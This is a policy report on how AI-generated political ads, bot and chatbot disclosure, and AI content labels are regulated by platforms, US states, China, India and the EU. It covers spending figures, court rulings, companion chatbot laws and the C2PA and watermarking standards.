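The September figures come from *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), which also reports that undisclosed ads made up 69% of the AI ads but 78% of the spending. Advertisers therefore spent about 60% more on the average undisclosed ad than on the average disclosed one. The October figures come from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), which adds that the ads ran in 34 states and that Republican advertisers paid for 81% of them. The Wesleyan project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle.

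The latest total is higher again, at $187 million. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published nine days after the election, credits the figure to the fact-checking organization Poynter and reports that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. It gives no disclosure rate, so October's 27% is the most recent. The $187 million is under 2% of the more than $10 billion that AdImpact estimated for all campaign advertising, as quoted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

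The fall in disclosure from 48% to 27% may reflect how the ads were found rather than a drop in advertisers' honesty. In May the project's staff had only just begun reviewing ads, so the count relied heavily on disclaimers and news reports. Ads with disclaimers are easier to find than subtle ones without them, which inflates the disclosure rate, particularly in the early figures. The true rate is probably below 27%.

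This does not show that seven in ten advertisers broke a rule, because the count includes any ad that AI "generated or enhanced", while Google and most states regulate only realistic and misleading depictions. About 20 states require no label at all. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) notes that many state laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. Ridout and Franz, who help direct the project, attribute much of the missing disclosure to the patchwork of state laws in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026).

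The count also can't show whether the platforms' rules work, because Wesleyan's totals combine television, streaming and online ads. These fall under quite different rules:

- **Broadcast and cable television.** Google's and Meta's rules do not apply. Federal law also forbids stations to censor ads by candidates themselves, so a station could not simply adopt Google's policy for them. It has more freedom with ads from outside groups.
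- **Streaming on a television set.** Wesleyan includes the YouTube app in this category, and ads there come under Google's rule. Other streaming services set their own conditions.
- **Online.** Wesleyan's spending data cover Meta, Google, Snapchat and X. Google's and Meta's rules apply to what they sell.

To test how well platforms enforce their rules, researchers would need to compare disclosure rates for AI ads by where the ads ran. They would also have to look at each ad as viewers saw it, because Meta adds its notice outside the video, and someone who watches only the video file could record a labeled ad as unlabeled. The Wesleyan data are good evidence that most AI ads reach voters without a disclaimer in the ad, but until someone does this work, they are weak evidence about how well Google or Meta enforces its rule.

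An ad can also carry an AI label that viewers may miss. Dale Leal describes an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in which a fake Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis. The notice that AI generated some of the video does not appear until 20 seconds in. The Express Tribune (2026) describes another ad with the words "AI-generated" in small, easily missed type in a lower corner. As written, Google's rule and Florida's both require more than this.

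Meta has one restriction that no state could easily copy. It accepted no new ads on politics or social issues in the United States from 27 October to 3 November 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*. Ads already running could continue, but advertisers could not change the ads' content. The restriction kept new deepfake ads off Facebook and Instagram in the final week, when rivals have the least time to reply, but the same ads could still start running on television.

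### The ruling against Montana's law

Advertisers have begun to challenge disclosure laws too. Montana's law restricts deepfakes of candidates in campaign material and, according to *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026), requires disclosure. On 16 September 2026, federal judge Susan Watters barred the state's attorney general and Commissioner of Political Practices from enforcing it against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that she acted on free-speech grounds and that the order let Bartel and the committee run the ads they had planned for that autumn's legislative races.

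The challengers succeeded where X had failed in Minnesota, partly because they could show a real threat of enforcement. Opponents had filed complaints during the primary, and the commissioner, Chris Gallus, had acted on them. The order protects only Bartel and his committee, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else. As a district court order, it also does not bind courts in other states.

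Disclosure laws in other states could also fail in court, since the California judge who struck down AB 2839 objected to forcing labels on parody. Laws that require a label only when an ad would deceive a reasonable viewer are more likely to survive than Michigan's, which also covers harmless AI content. Google and Meta can still require labels in states whose laws fail.

### Why the platforms stopped selling political ads in Europe

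In the European Union, the law came first, and the platforms then left the political advertising market. The EU adopted its regulation on political advertising in March 2024, and most of it applied from 10 October 2025. Every political ad must carry a label and a notice that identifies the sponsor, the amount spent and the election concerned. Advertisers can target people online only with their explicit consent, and sponsors from outside the EU cannot buy ads in the three months before a vote. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. The regulation's references to AI concern how ads reach their audience, not how they are made.

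Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the rules applied. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025 and stopped that October. Google objected that the definition of a political ad was too broad to apply reliably, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Outsiders can't easily check those claims, but political ads are a small part of either company's income, so leaving cost them little. Neither company now sells political ads in the EU, so their own AI disclosure rules for these ads no longer apply there. Parties can still post AI-made videos for free, under the rules for ordinary posts.

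Google had similarly stopped selling state and local election ads in Washington State in 2018, after state regulators required sellers to keep detailed records and hand them over. In both places the law put heavy duties on the company selling the ad. The American AI disclosure laws mostly put the duty on the advertiser, as Google's own rule does, and neither Google nor Meta has stopped selling political ads nationwide because of them.

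## Telling people that they are talking to a bot

A bot is an account or program that posts or replies without a person writing each message. Unlike rules on AI in political ads, which are about what an ad shows, rules on bots are mostly about who is speaking, so a bot that posts only true statements can still break them.

Companies and lawmakers have worried about three kinds of bots. Spam bots send one message from many accounts. Others pass for human users, often to make a cause or a celebrity look popular. Chatbots talk to one person at a time, sometimes for hours. Twitter had rules against spammers years before it required bots to identify themselves, and by then California had passed a disclosure law.

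### Twitter's early rules were about spam

In September 2016, Twitter's *Automation rules and best practices* treated automated replies to large numbers of strangers as abuse. Twitter welcomed harmless bots, such as one that posted whenever the Hubble telescope passed overhead.

Twitter tightened these rules on 21 February 2018, telling developers that their apps could no longer use several accounts at once to post near-identical messages, or to like, retweet or follow (Twitter, 2018). It also removed this ability from TweetDeck, its own tool for managing accounts. Developers had until 23 March to comply or risk suspension.

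Robert Hertzberg, a California state senator, had introduced a bill on bots 16 days earlier, but it can't have prompted the change, which Twitter had already announced in January. Unlike the bill, the rule limited what bots could do together, and a single bot posing as an invented person did not break it.

### California's first draft

Hertzberg's bill, SB 1001, was broad at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a ban on using any bot to mislead Californians online without disclosing that it was a bot. The draft defined a bot as software that imitates a person so well that a reasonable person could not tell the difference. It would also have required platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors to let users report suspected bots, decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove each one, and send the state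 attorney general a report every two months.

In the analysis, committee staff treated platforms' own rules against buying followers as a failed substitute for a law. They noted that most major platforms already had such rules, but that a platform's success depended largely on its number of active users, which gave it a "perverse incentive" to ignore fake ones. They cited a New York Times investigation of Devumi, a company that had sold more than 200 million Twitter followers to over 200,000 customers. At least 55,000 of its fake accounts used the names, photographs or other details of real people.

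### Why the platform duties disappeared

In May, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Hertzberg to withdraw the bill. EFF (2018) argued that people speak through bots, so a label on every bot would compel speech from poets, satirists and artists whose work might depend on leaving the audience unsure. It also argued that the 72-hour duty would lead platforms to label or delete real people. Platforms guess which accounts are automated from clues such as typing rhythm and internet addresses, and can mistake people who dictate their posts or use privacy software for bots. Some accounts are run by a person and a program together.

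Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Internet Association, also opposed the bill. The Senate passed it with the 72-hour duty intact, according to Techwire. On 21 June, an amendment in the Assembly removed every platform duty and limited the ban to bots that promote sales or try to influence votes (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1001*, 2018).

Hertzberg still wanted the duties in August. He told Eaves (2018), in *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot*, that making platforms find undisclosed bots would make the law "meaningful", but that the companies were "balking pretty heavily". He confirmed that Twitter and Facebook had lobbyists working against him in Sacramento. When Eaves asked whether companies might be unable to identify some bots, he said he did not know, but that they should at least make a reasonable attempt.

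EFF later took some of the credit for the changes, which it said it had worked on with Hertzberg's office. It is difficult to say whether pressure from EFF or from companies mattered more. EFF's free-speech argument explains the limit to sales and votes quite well, but both EFF and companies wanted the platform duties removed. A rival bill, AB 1950, would have put even more duties on platforms by requiring them to identify and label automated accounts, but it died in an Assembly committee.

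EFF traced the 72-hour procedure to the copyright notice system, which was also Congress's model for removing intimate images. Dropping the procedure may have saved the rest of the bill. California reused the 72-hour deadline in AB 2655, the election deepfake law that a judge blocked under Section 230.

### What SB 1001 covers

Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 1001 on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person. Someone who uses one breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

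- They intend to mislead people about the fact that it is a bot.
- They do so in order to deceive people knowingly about the content of the message.
- Their aim is to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is safe. Taken literally, the middle condition leaves a large gap, because a bot with a human name and photograph could post accurate reasons to vote for a candidate without deceiving voters about the content. Lawyers have read the law more cautiously. Sampson and Van Eecke write in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that the sales condition has generally been read to include any customer-service bot. A company would be sensible to act on that reading, although the text seems narrower.

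The ban applies anywhere online, although EFF welcomed what it read as a limit to platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. That threshold has little effect because it only helps define "online platform", a term that otherwise appears only in a clause confirming that platforms have no duties.

The law specifies no enforcer or penalty. California's unfair competition law partly fills this gap by letting the attorney general, local prosecutors and people who have lost money sue over unlawful business practices. This works better for sales than for politics, because a voter fooled by a bot has usually lost no money. There is no well-known case of a California prosecutor suing over an undisclosed bot.

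In 2025, two Assembly members tried to widen the law with *California AB 410* (California Legislature, 2025). The bill covered any automated account or application that "a reasonable person could believe is a human being", which is close to the definition Hertzberg had abandoned. It would also have required chatbots to disclose what they are, according to CCIA (2025), a technology trade group. The Assembly passed it, but a Senate committee shelved it that August (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025), so the 2018 text still stands.

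### Twitter and Meta after the law

Twitter first asked developers to identify their bots on 10 March 2020, when Hamblock (2020) announced in *Updates to the Twitter Developer Policy* that they should state in an account's bio or profile that it was a bot, what it was for and who ran it. This was 17 months after Brown signed SB 1001 and eight months after it took effect, so the lead time is negative by either date.

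Twitter's rule was broader than the law. It applied to poetry bots and weather bots as well as bots that sold things, and it required the operator to be named. A state that required the same would have faced EFF's objections about art and anonymity. Hamblock's post does not mention California, so the order of events is the only evidence that the law influenced the rule.

Enforcement was weak at first. Twitter began testing a label for automated accounts in September 2021 and made it available to all of them in February 2022, according to The Next Web's *You’ll now be able to identify Twitter bot accounts by a label* (2022). Owners had to opt in, so a dishonest operator could ignore the label. Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot* reported that the company would not audit the accounts that opted in.

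X, formerly Twitter, now has stricter written rules. It requires automated accounts to carry the label, disclose the operator in the bio and link to an account that a person manages. It also prohibits bots from impersonating humans. Since at least April 2026, X's *Automation rules* have required anyone who wants to run a bot that writes replies with AI to get X's written approval first. X's *About automated account labels* is inconsistent. It states that the rules require the label, but a few lines later still describes it as something for accounts that accept an invitation to a test group.

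Meta's rule for businesses that run chatbots on Messenger and Instagram is explicitly tied to the law. Its *Messenger Platform and IG Messaging API policy* requires disclosure "when required by applicable law" and directs developers to pay special attention to users in California and Germany. Everywhere else, Meta only recommends disclosure. Germany has required labels on automated content from human-looking accounts on social networks since November 2020, under its Interstate Media Treaty.

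A rule with this wording cannot predict a law, because it has no force until a law exists. Meta did add that, where disclosure is mandatory, it must come at the start of a conversation, after a significant lapse of time, and when a chat passes from a human to a bot. SB 1001 requires only that a disclosure be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people. The page was last updated on 28 September 2026, and it still singles out only California and Germany, although several newer laws also apply to chatbots.

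### Google's promise about Duplex

Google made an earlier and more ambitious promise about Duplex, a phone assistant that calls businesses to book appointments. It presented Duplex on 8 May 2018. Leviathan and Matias (2018) wrote in *Google Duplex* that people found it frustrating to talk to "stilted computerized voices". At Google's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex said "ummm" like a person, and the staff who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine.

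The audience was impressed, but many others were angry. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying". Google responded on 10 May that it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in" (Fortune, 2018). At a staff meeting later that month, executives said Duplex would identify itself as the Google assistant and, in some places, tell people that it was recording the call, according to BloombergQuint's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded*.

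Public criticism led to this promise within two days, and there is no sign that a bill influenced it. SB 1001 would not have applied to Duplex, because it covers online accounts, not phone calls. The closest legal match is a European duty that began to apply more than eight years later.

### Laws on chatbots

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, American states shifted their focus from fake accounts to chatbots. Utah's 2024 law required businesses to tell customers they were using AI if asked. Maine's Chatbot Disclosure Act of June 2025 went further, requiring businesses to tell consumers that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable consumer might be misled. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) lists the Maine act among that year's new laws. Unlike SB 1001, neither law requires proof that the business meant to deceive anyone.

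New York and California then passed laws on AI companions, which are chatbots built to keep up a relationship with the user. New York's law was enacted in May 2025 and took effect on 5 November. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Both require operators to disclose that the companion is not human and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. New York requires the notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that.

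By September 2026, 12 states had companion bot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All 12 require disclosure that the user is talking to a bot, but their rules on reminders differ. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compared 11 of them in June, before Hawaii's governor signed that state's bill.

| Reminder during a long conversation | States |
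|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Washington's law also requires companies to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. All the states except Hawaii exempt chatbots that businesses use for narrower purposes, such as customer service.

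Some companies were already doing part of this. OpenAI's usage policies in 2023 required developers to tell users when they were talking to an AI system. In October 2024, seven months before New York's law, the popular companion app Character.AI announced that it would add a clearer disclaimer to every chat saying that the character was not a real person, and would notify users who had spent an hour on the app.

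Character.AI's measures resemble the later laws, but it announced them in the same week that a Florida mother sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. That lawsuit also drew lawmakers' attention to companion apps, so it is a likely cause of both the measures and the laws. The details also differ, since Character.AI had a permanent disclaimer and a separate notice about time, while New York requires a reminder repeated every three hours. Most of the states share the same interval, which looks more like borrowing from one another than from Character.AI.

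### The duty in the European Union

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, not just companion chatbots. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, no later than their first interaction. The rule does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some systems that police may lawfully use to detect crime. The Act sets no interval for reminders.

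The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not change that date. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that only the separate duty to mark AI-generated content was delayed, until 2 December and only for older systems. The Commission published guidelines on 20 July. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes them as non-binding but intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq (2026).

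The table sets X's current rule beside three of the laws.

| Element | X's rule (2026) | California's SB 1001 (2019) | New York's companion law (2025) | EU Article 50(1) (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Accounts automated through X's developer tools | Automated online accounts | Chatbots that simulate a continuing human relationship | AI systems that interact directly with people |
| Who bears the duty | The developer who runs the bot | The person who uses the bot | The operator of the chatbot | The provider of the system |
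| Trigger | Running an automated account | Intent to deceive, for a sale or a vote | The start of an interaction, then every three hours | The first interaction |
| Required action | Add a label, name the operator and link a human-run account | Disclose the bot clearly | Tell the user that it is not human | Design the system so that people know it is AI |
| Exemptions | Apps that do not post or interact | Platforms and web hosts | Customer service and other business uses | Cases where it is obvious; some police systems |
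| Enforcement | X, by suspending apps and accounts | None named | The attorney general, by fines of up to $15,000 a day | National authorities, by fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover |

X's rule and SB 1001 put the duty to disclose on whoever runs the bot, while the newer laws put it on the company that supplies the chatbot. Google accepted the same responsibility in 2018, when it promised to build disclosure into Duplex. Article 50(1) is the closest of these laws to Google's promise, but the similarity is weak evidence of copying because others had the same idea. An expert group advising the Commission recommended in 2019 that AI systems should not present themselves as human.

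The disclosure rules in force in December 2026 include SB 1001, the Utah and Maine laws, the companion laws of New York, California and Hawaii, and Article 50(1). Oregon's and Washington's laws start on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Tobey and colleagues also give 2027 for the remaining seven laws, but Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut. A company with users in Connecticut would be wise to assume the earlier date.

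### Do the rules work?

Radivojevic and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested how well platforms enforce their bot rules. For *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), they read the policies of eight platforms, including X, Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and LinkedIn, and then tried to launch AI-powered bots on each. They succeeded on all eight, though it was harder on Meta's platforms. The bots posted only harmless tests, which a platform may reasonably care less about than spam. But disclosure rules apply to harmless bots too, and a platform can't check whether a bot's owner has disclosed it if it can't detect the bot.

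Businesses also have a reason not to disclose their bots. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers were curter with the disclosed chatbot and thought it knew less, though the software was the same. Purchases fell less when the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had previous experience with AI.

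The experiment predates ChatGPT, and the effect may be smaller now that people are much more used to talking to AI. If it is still even a fraction of that size, a company that discloses voluntarily will lose sales to competitors that don't. That would help explain why Meta requires its business customers to disclose their bots only where a law already requires it.

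## Labels on AI-generated posts

A label leaves a post online and adds a notice that AI made or altered it. Platforms began requiring such labels in 2023. By then, a group of technology and media companies had published a standard for recording a file's origin inside the file. If any private practice on AI harms became a model for later laws, it was probably one of these two.

### The rules at TikTok, YouTube and Meta

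TikTok announced its rule on 21 March 2023 and applied it from 21 April. It required users to label AI content containing realistic images, audio or video, at first with a caption or sticker. That September, TikTok's *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023) announced a labeling tool and tests of automatic labels. Partnership on AI's case study, *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, describes deciding where to require disclosure as difficult. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit, and TikTok had joined its voluntary code on synthetic media.

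YouTube announced its rule on 14 November 2023 and put it into effect on 18 March 2024. The rule, described in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, requires creators to disclose any such content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event, such as a swapped face or a tornado heading for a real town. They need not disclose beauty filters, AI-written scripts, or clearly unrealistic scenes such as someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. The label normally appears in the expandable description, and on the video itself only for sensitive topics such as health and elections. At launch, YouTube postponed penalties to give creators time to adjust.

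On 6 February 2024, Meta announced how it would label AI-generated posts, and it began adding labels that May. It identified images made with other companies' AI tools by reading hidden markers in them, and told users to declare realistic AI-generated video and audio. The labels first read "Made with AI", but photographers complained that they were appearing on real photographs with minor retouching, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

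### How a label reaches a post

The simplest way to label AI-generated posts is to have uploaders declare them. YouTube asks uploaders one question about altered content during the upload, as its *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* explains, and its own AI effects for short videos fill in the answer automatically. Declaration fails when uploaders forget, misunderstand the rule or want to deceive people, and lawmakers worry most about deliberate deception.

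Provenance metadata is machine-readable information attached to a file that records how someone made it and with what tool. It does not depend on the uploader's honesty. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification firm Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, and it published the first version of the standard in January 2022. Google, OpenAI and Meta joined its steering committee in 2024, so the big social platforms adopted a standard that others had started.

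When an AI tool that supports C2PA creates an image, it writes a record of what made the image and when. It adds a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the image to the record, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer, and recompute the hash to see whether the image still matches the record. An editing program can add its own signed record, so the file accumulates a history.

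A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the picture is true. The bigger problem is that the record is easy to lose. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that metadata can disappear when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file. A screenshot doesn't keep it either. A platform therefore can't tell from a missing record whether a picture is real, because it could be a real photograph, a fake whose record was removed, or the output of a tool that never supported the standard.

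Watermarks are harder to remove because they are part of the content. An image generator can shift pixel values in a pattern that people can't see but software can detect, and a text generator can slightly favor certain words. The pattern often survives compression and resizing, although a determined attacker may still destroy it. Each company generally has its own watermark, so a platform needs a separate detector for each one. Watermarks also work poorly on short passages of text.

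The last method is to analyze the content itself for traces of AI. This is the only option for images from tools that add neither metadata nor a watermark. The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice on labels judged in 2026 that such detection was not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard. It can also wrongly label a genuine photograph as AI-generated, which casts doubt on the photographer.

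### How often platforms miss AI content

For an audit published in October 2025, reporters at Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labeled about 30% of the posts. Pinterest did best, labeling a little over half. Google and Meta failed to label some posts made with their own AI tools, which should be easiest for them to detect.

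The reporters chose the tools and images, so 30% is not the labeling rate for all AI posts. Uploaders who declare their videos would raise it, and people who use obscure tools or strip the markers would lower it. The audit is still the most useful evidence on automatic labeling, and it found poor results. The Washington Post ran a smaller test the same month, uploading one fake video from OpenAI's Sora to eight services. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and it put that notice in the description. One video shows little about rates, but the file carried C2PA metadata, a signed statement that it was AI-made, which the other seven services did not pass on to viewers.

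The EU's numbers are far larger but harder to interpret. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms file a statement of reasons in a public database when they restrict a post. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examines the statements platforms filed under "synthetic media" between 25 September 2023 and 28 April 2026.

| Action on synthetic media | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
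| Removal | About 129.8 million | 85% |
| Demotion, so that fewer people see the post | About 19.1 million | 12% |
| Label | About 1.4 million | 1% |
| All statements, including other actions | About 153.1 million | 100% |

Sekwenz warns against concluding from these figures that platforms remove AI content about 90 times as often as they label it. Platforms classify the statements themselves, and nobody has independently validated the records. Several statements can concern the same post. The counts do not measure how much synthetic media there is, or show that a platform acted because a post was synthetic. For instance, a company might remove an AI-made picture as spam or nudity. The database also cannot show how often platforms add labels without filing a statement. This probably happens often, because a label that leaves a post fully visible hardly restricts it.

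The breakdown by company supports the warning. Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads account for about 98% of the statements, and with X they account for practically all of them. The data therefore mostly reflect how Meta reports its decisions. TikTok and YouTube both label AI videos, so they must be recording those decisions under other headings or not at all.

### China regulated labels before TikTok did

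China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and similar AI content, took effect on 10 January 2023 and required visible labels on AI content that might confuse the public. TikTok's rule took effect three months later, so it came after the first comparable law. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, also runs Douyin, the version of the app for China, which had to follow the law and published its own labeling rules in May 2023. ByteDance therefore knew about mandatory labels when TikTok adopted them elsewhere. TikTok's announcement credits outside experts and its safety councils and does not mention China, so any influence from the Chinese law is a guess.

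The broader Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country, at the time of their study, with nationwide rules that strictly required labels on AI content of every type. AI services must add a visible label and hidden metadata. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must check:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
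- If there is no metadata but the uploader declares AI use, the label states that the content may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds other signs of AI, the label states that it suspects AI.

These steps combine the methods that TikTok, YouTube and Meta had been using, and the graded wording sensibly reflects how reliable each one is. However, the metadata format comes from a Chinese national standard, not from C2PA.

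### India and California

India's amended internet rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Platforms with more than five million registered users in the country must ask uploaders whether realistic audio or images are AI-made, use technical tools to check the answer, and prominently label what is AI-made. An October 2025 draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image, but the government dropped this requirement after industry objections. The final rules exempt routine edits such as color adjustment and noise reduction.

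India's law is the closest of these to a platform's own rule. Since 2024, YouTube had asked uploaders whether their videos contained realistic AI-generated content, sometimes added a label when they didn't answer honestly, and exempted color changes. India required platforms to ask the question and check the answers. But China had done the same six months earlier, and any law on realistic fakes needs an exemption for small edits, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that Indian officials worked from YouTube's rule.

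California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, applies to companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden information in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, and offer a free tool for detecting it. A second law, AB 853 of October 2025, delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027. These platforms will have to look for provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body and show users that it exists, and they will not be allowed to knowingly remove it.

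The law does not name C2PA, but that description fits it better than anything else in use. The platform duties also address the fault that the Washington Post's test exposed. However, a platform could comply without labeling any file that arrives without metadata, and people trying to deceive would upload such files.

| Element | YouTube (2024) | China (2025) | India (2026) | EU Article 50(4) (2026) | California platform duties (2027) |
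|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Realistic altered or synthetic content | AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Realistic AI-made or altered images, audio and video | Deepfakes, and some AI-made text on matters of public interest | Files that carry recognized provenance data |
| Who bears the duty | The uploader | AI services, platforms and users | Platforms, with extra duties for large ones | Whoever uses the AI system professionally | Platforms with over two million monthly users |
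| Trigger | Uploading | Creating or posting the content | Creating or posting the content | Publishing the content | The presence of provenance data |
| Required action | Declare it | Add visible and hidden labels; check posts | Ask uploaders, check and label | Disclose that AI made or altered it | Show users the data and do not strip it |
| Exemptions | Unrealistic content and minor edits | Unlabeled copies for users who ask and accept responsibility | Routine good-faith edits | Personal use; lighter rules for art and satire; text under editorial control | Files without such data |
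| Enforcement | YouTube, by adding labels itself | Internet regulator and other agencies | Loss of legal protection for users' posts | Fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover | Penalties of $5,000 per violation per day |

### The EU Act and its code

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a way machines can detect. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the Act's term for people and organizations that use AI professionally, to disclose deepfakes visibly.

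The second duty did not come from the platforms' label rules, because the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 already required disclosure of deepfakes, almost two years before TikTok announced its rule. The proposal also limited the duty to content that would falsely seem authentic. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that the duty therefore does not cover content that defies the laws of nature. The unicorn in YouTube's example would be exempt in Europe too, but the European definition is older than YouTube's rule.

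The case for private origins is stronger for the marking duty. The 2021 proposal did not include it, and negotiators added it before they reached a deal in December 2023. In July 2023, seven American AI companies had promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar markers. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, list "cryptographic methods for proving provenance and authenticity" among the possible techniques. C2PA's name also includes "provenance" and "authenticity", though both are common terms in the field.

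The Act left the choice of technique to a code of practice. The final version came out on 10 June 2026, after a first draft in December 2025 and a second in March. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, appointed six independent experts to write it. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, over 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rights holders and member states contributed. That number looks doubtful, because the first draft, the Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), reported 187 written submissions and hundreds of participants. The Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content* lists AI providers and developers of marking tools among the participants, so some of the companies that must follow the code helped to shape it.

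The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), written by six experts, concludes that no single technique is good enough for most content online. Signatories must therefore combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short passages need neither. The marks should survive ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and screenshots. Signatories must also offer detection tools, free to most users. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the file that points to the right detector.

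The code does not mention C2PA either. But IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news media, writes that no other technology meets its criteria for signed metadata. IPTC has an interest in that reading, since it runs a verification scheme for news publishers built on C2PA. The code supports the point, though. Bontcheva and colleagues state that standards for making the techniques work across companies do not yet exist, "except for digitally signed metadata". Signatories must adopt established standards for their metadata from the start, which in practice means using C2PA.

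This is fairly strong evidence that a private standard served as a draft for official rules. The industry standard, C2PA, came out in January 2022, and 53 months later an official code required something that only C2PA provides. C2PA is not compulsory, because companies may refuse to sign the code or prove that another technique works equally well. But a company that refuses has to justify its methods to the national authorities separately. The coalition's software and media companies wrote the standard before any of the big social platforms joined. TikTok, YouTube and Meta contributed mainly by adopting it.

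The code's rules on visible labels are less strict than some American ones. It offers an optional EU icon for content that AI generated or modified. Deployers can place a notice on a satirical or artistic work in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). California's AB 2839 had required a disclaimer in a set format.

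Meta signed the code. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), the company's European policy chief, presented this as a continuation of its 2024 labeling work and warned that too many different labels could overwhelm people. Meta has a commercial reason to resist new labels because it already has its own. But participants in the drafting workshops raised the same worry, according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025), and the Oversight Board had also raised it in the Biden case.

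### Which dates moved in 2026

The visible-label duty in Article 50(4) began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2) for AI systems on the market by 2 August. The Commission had proposed an extension to February 2027.

The longer delays apply to other parts of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk AI systems used in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Deployers do not have to label old material, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

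### What the EU left to the platforms

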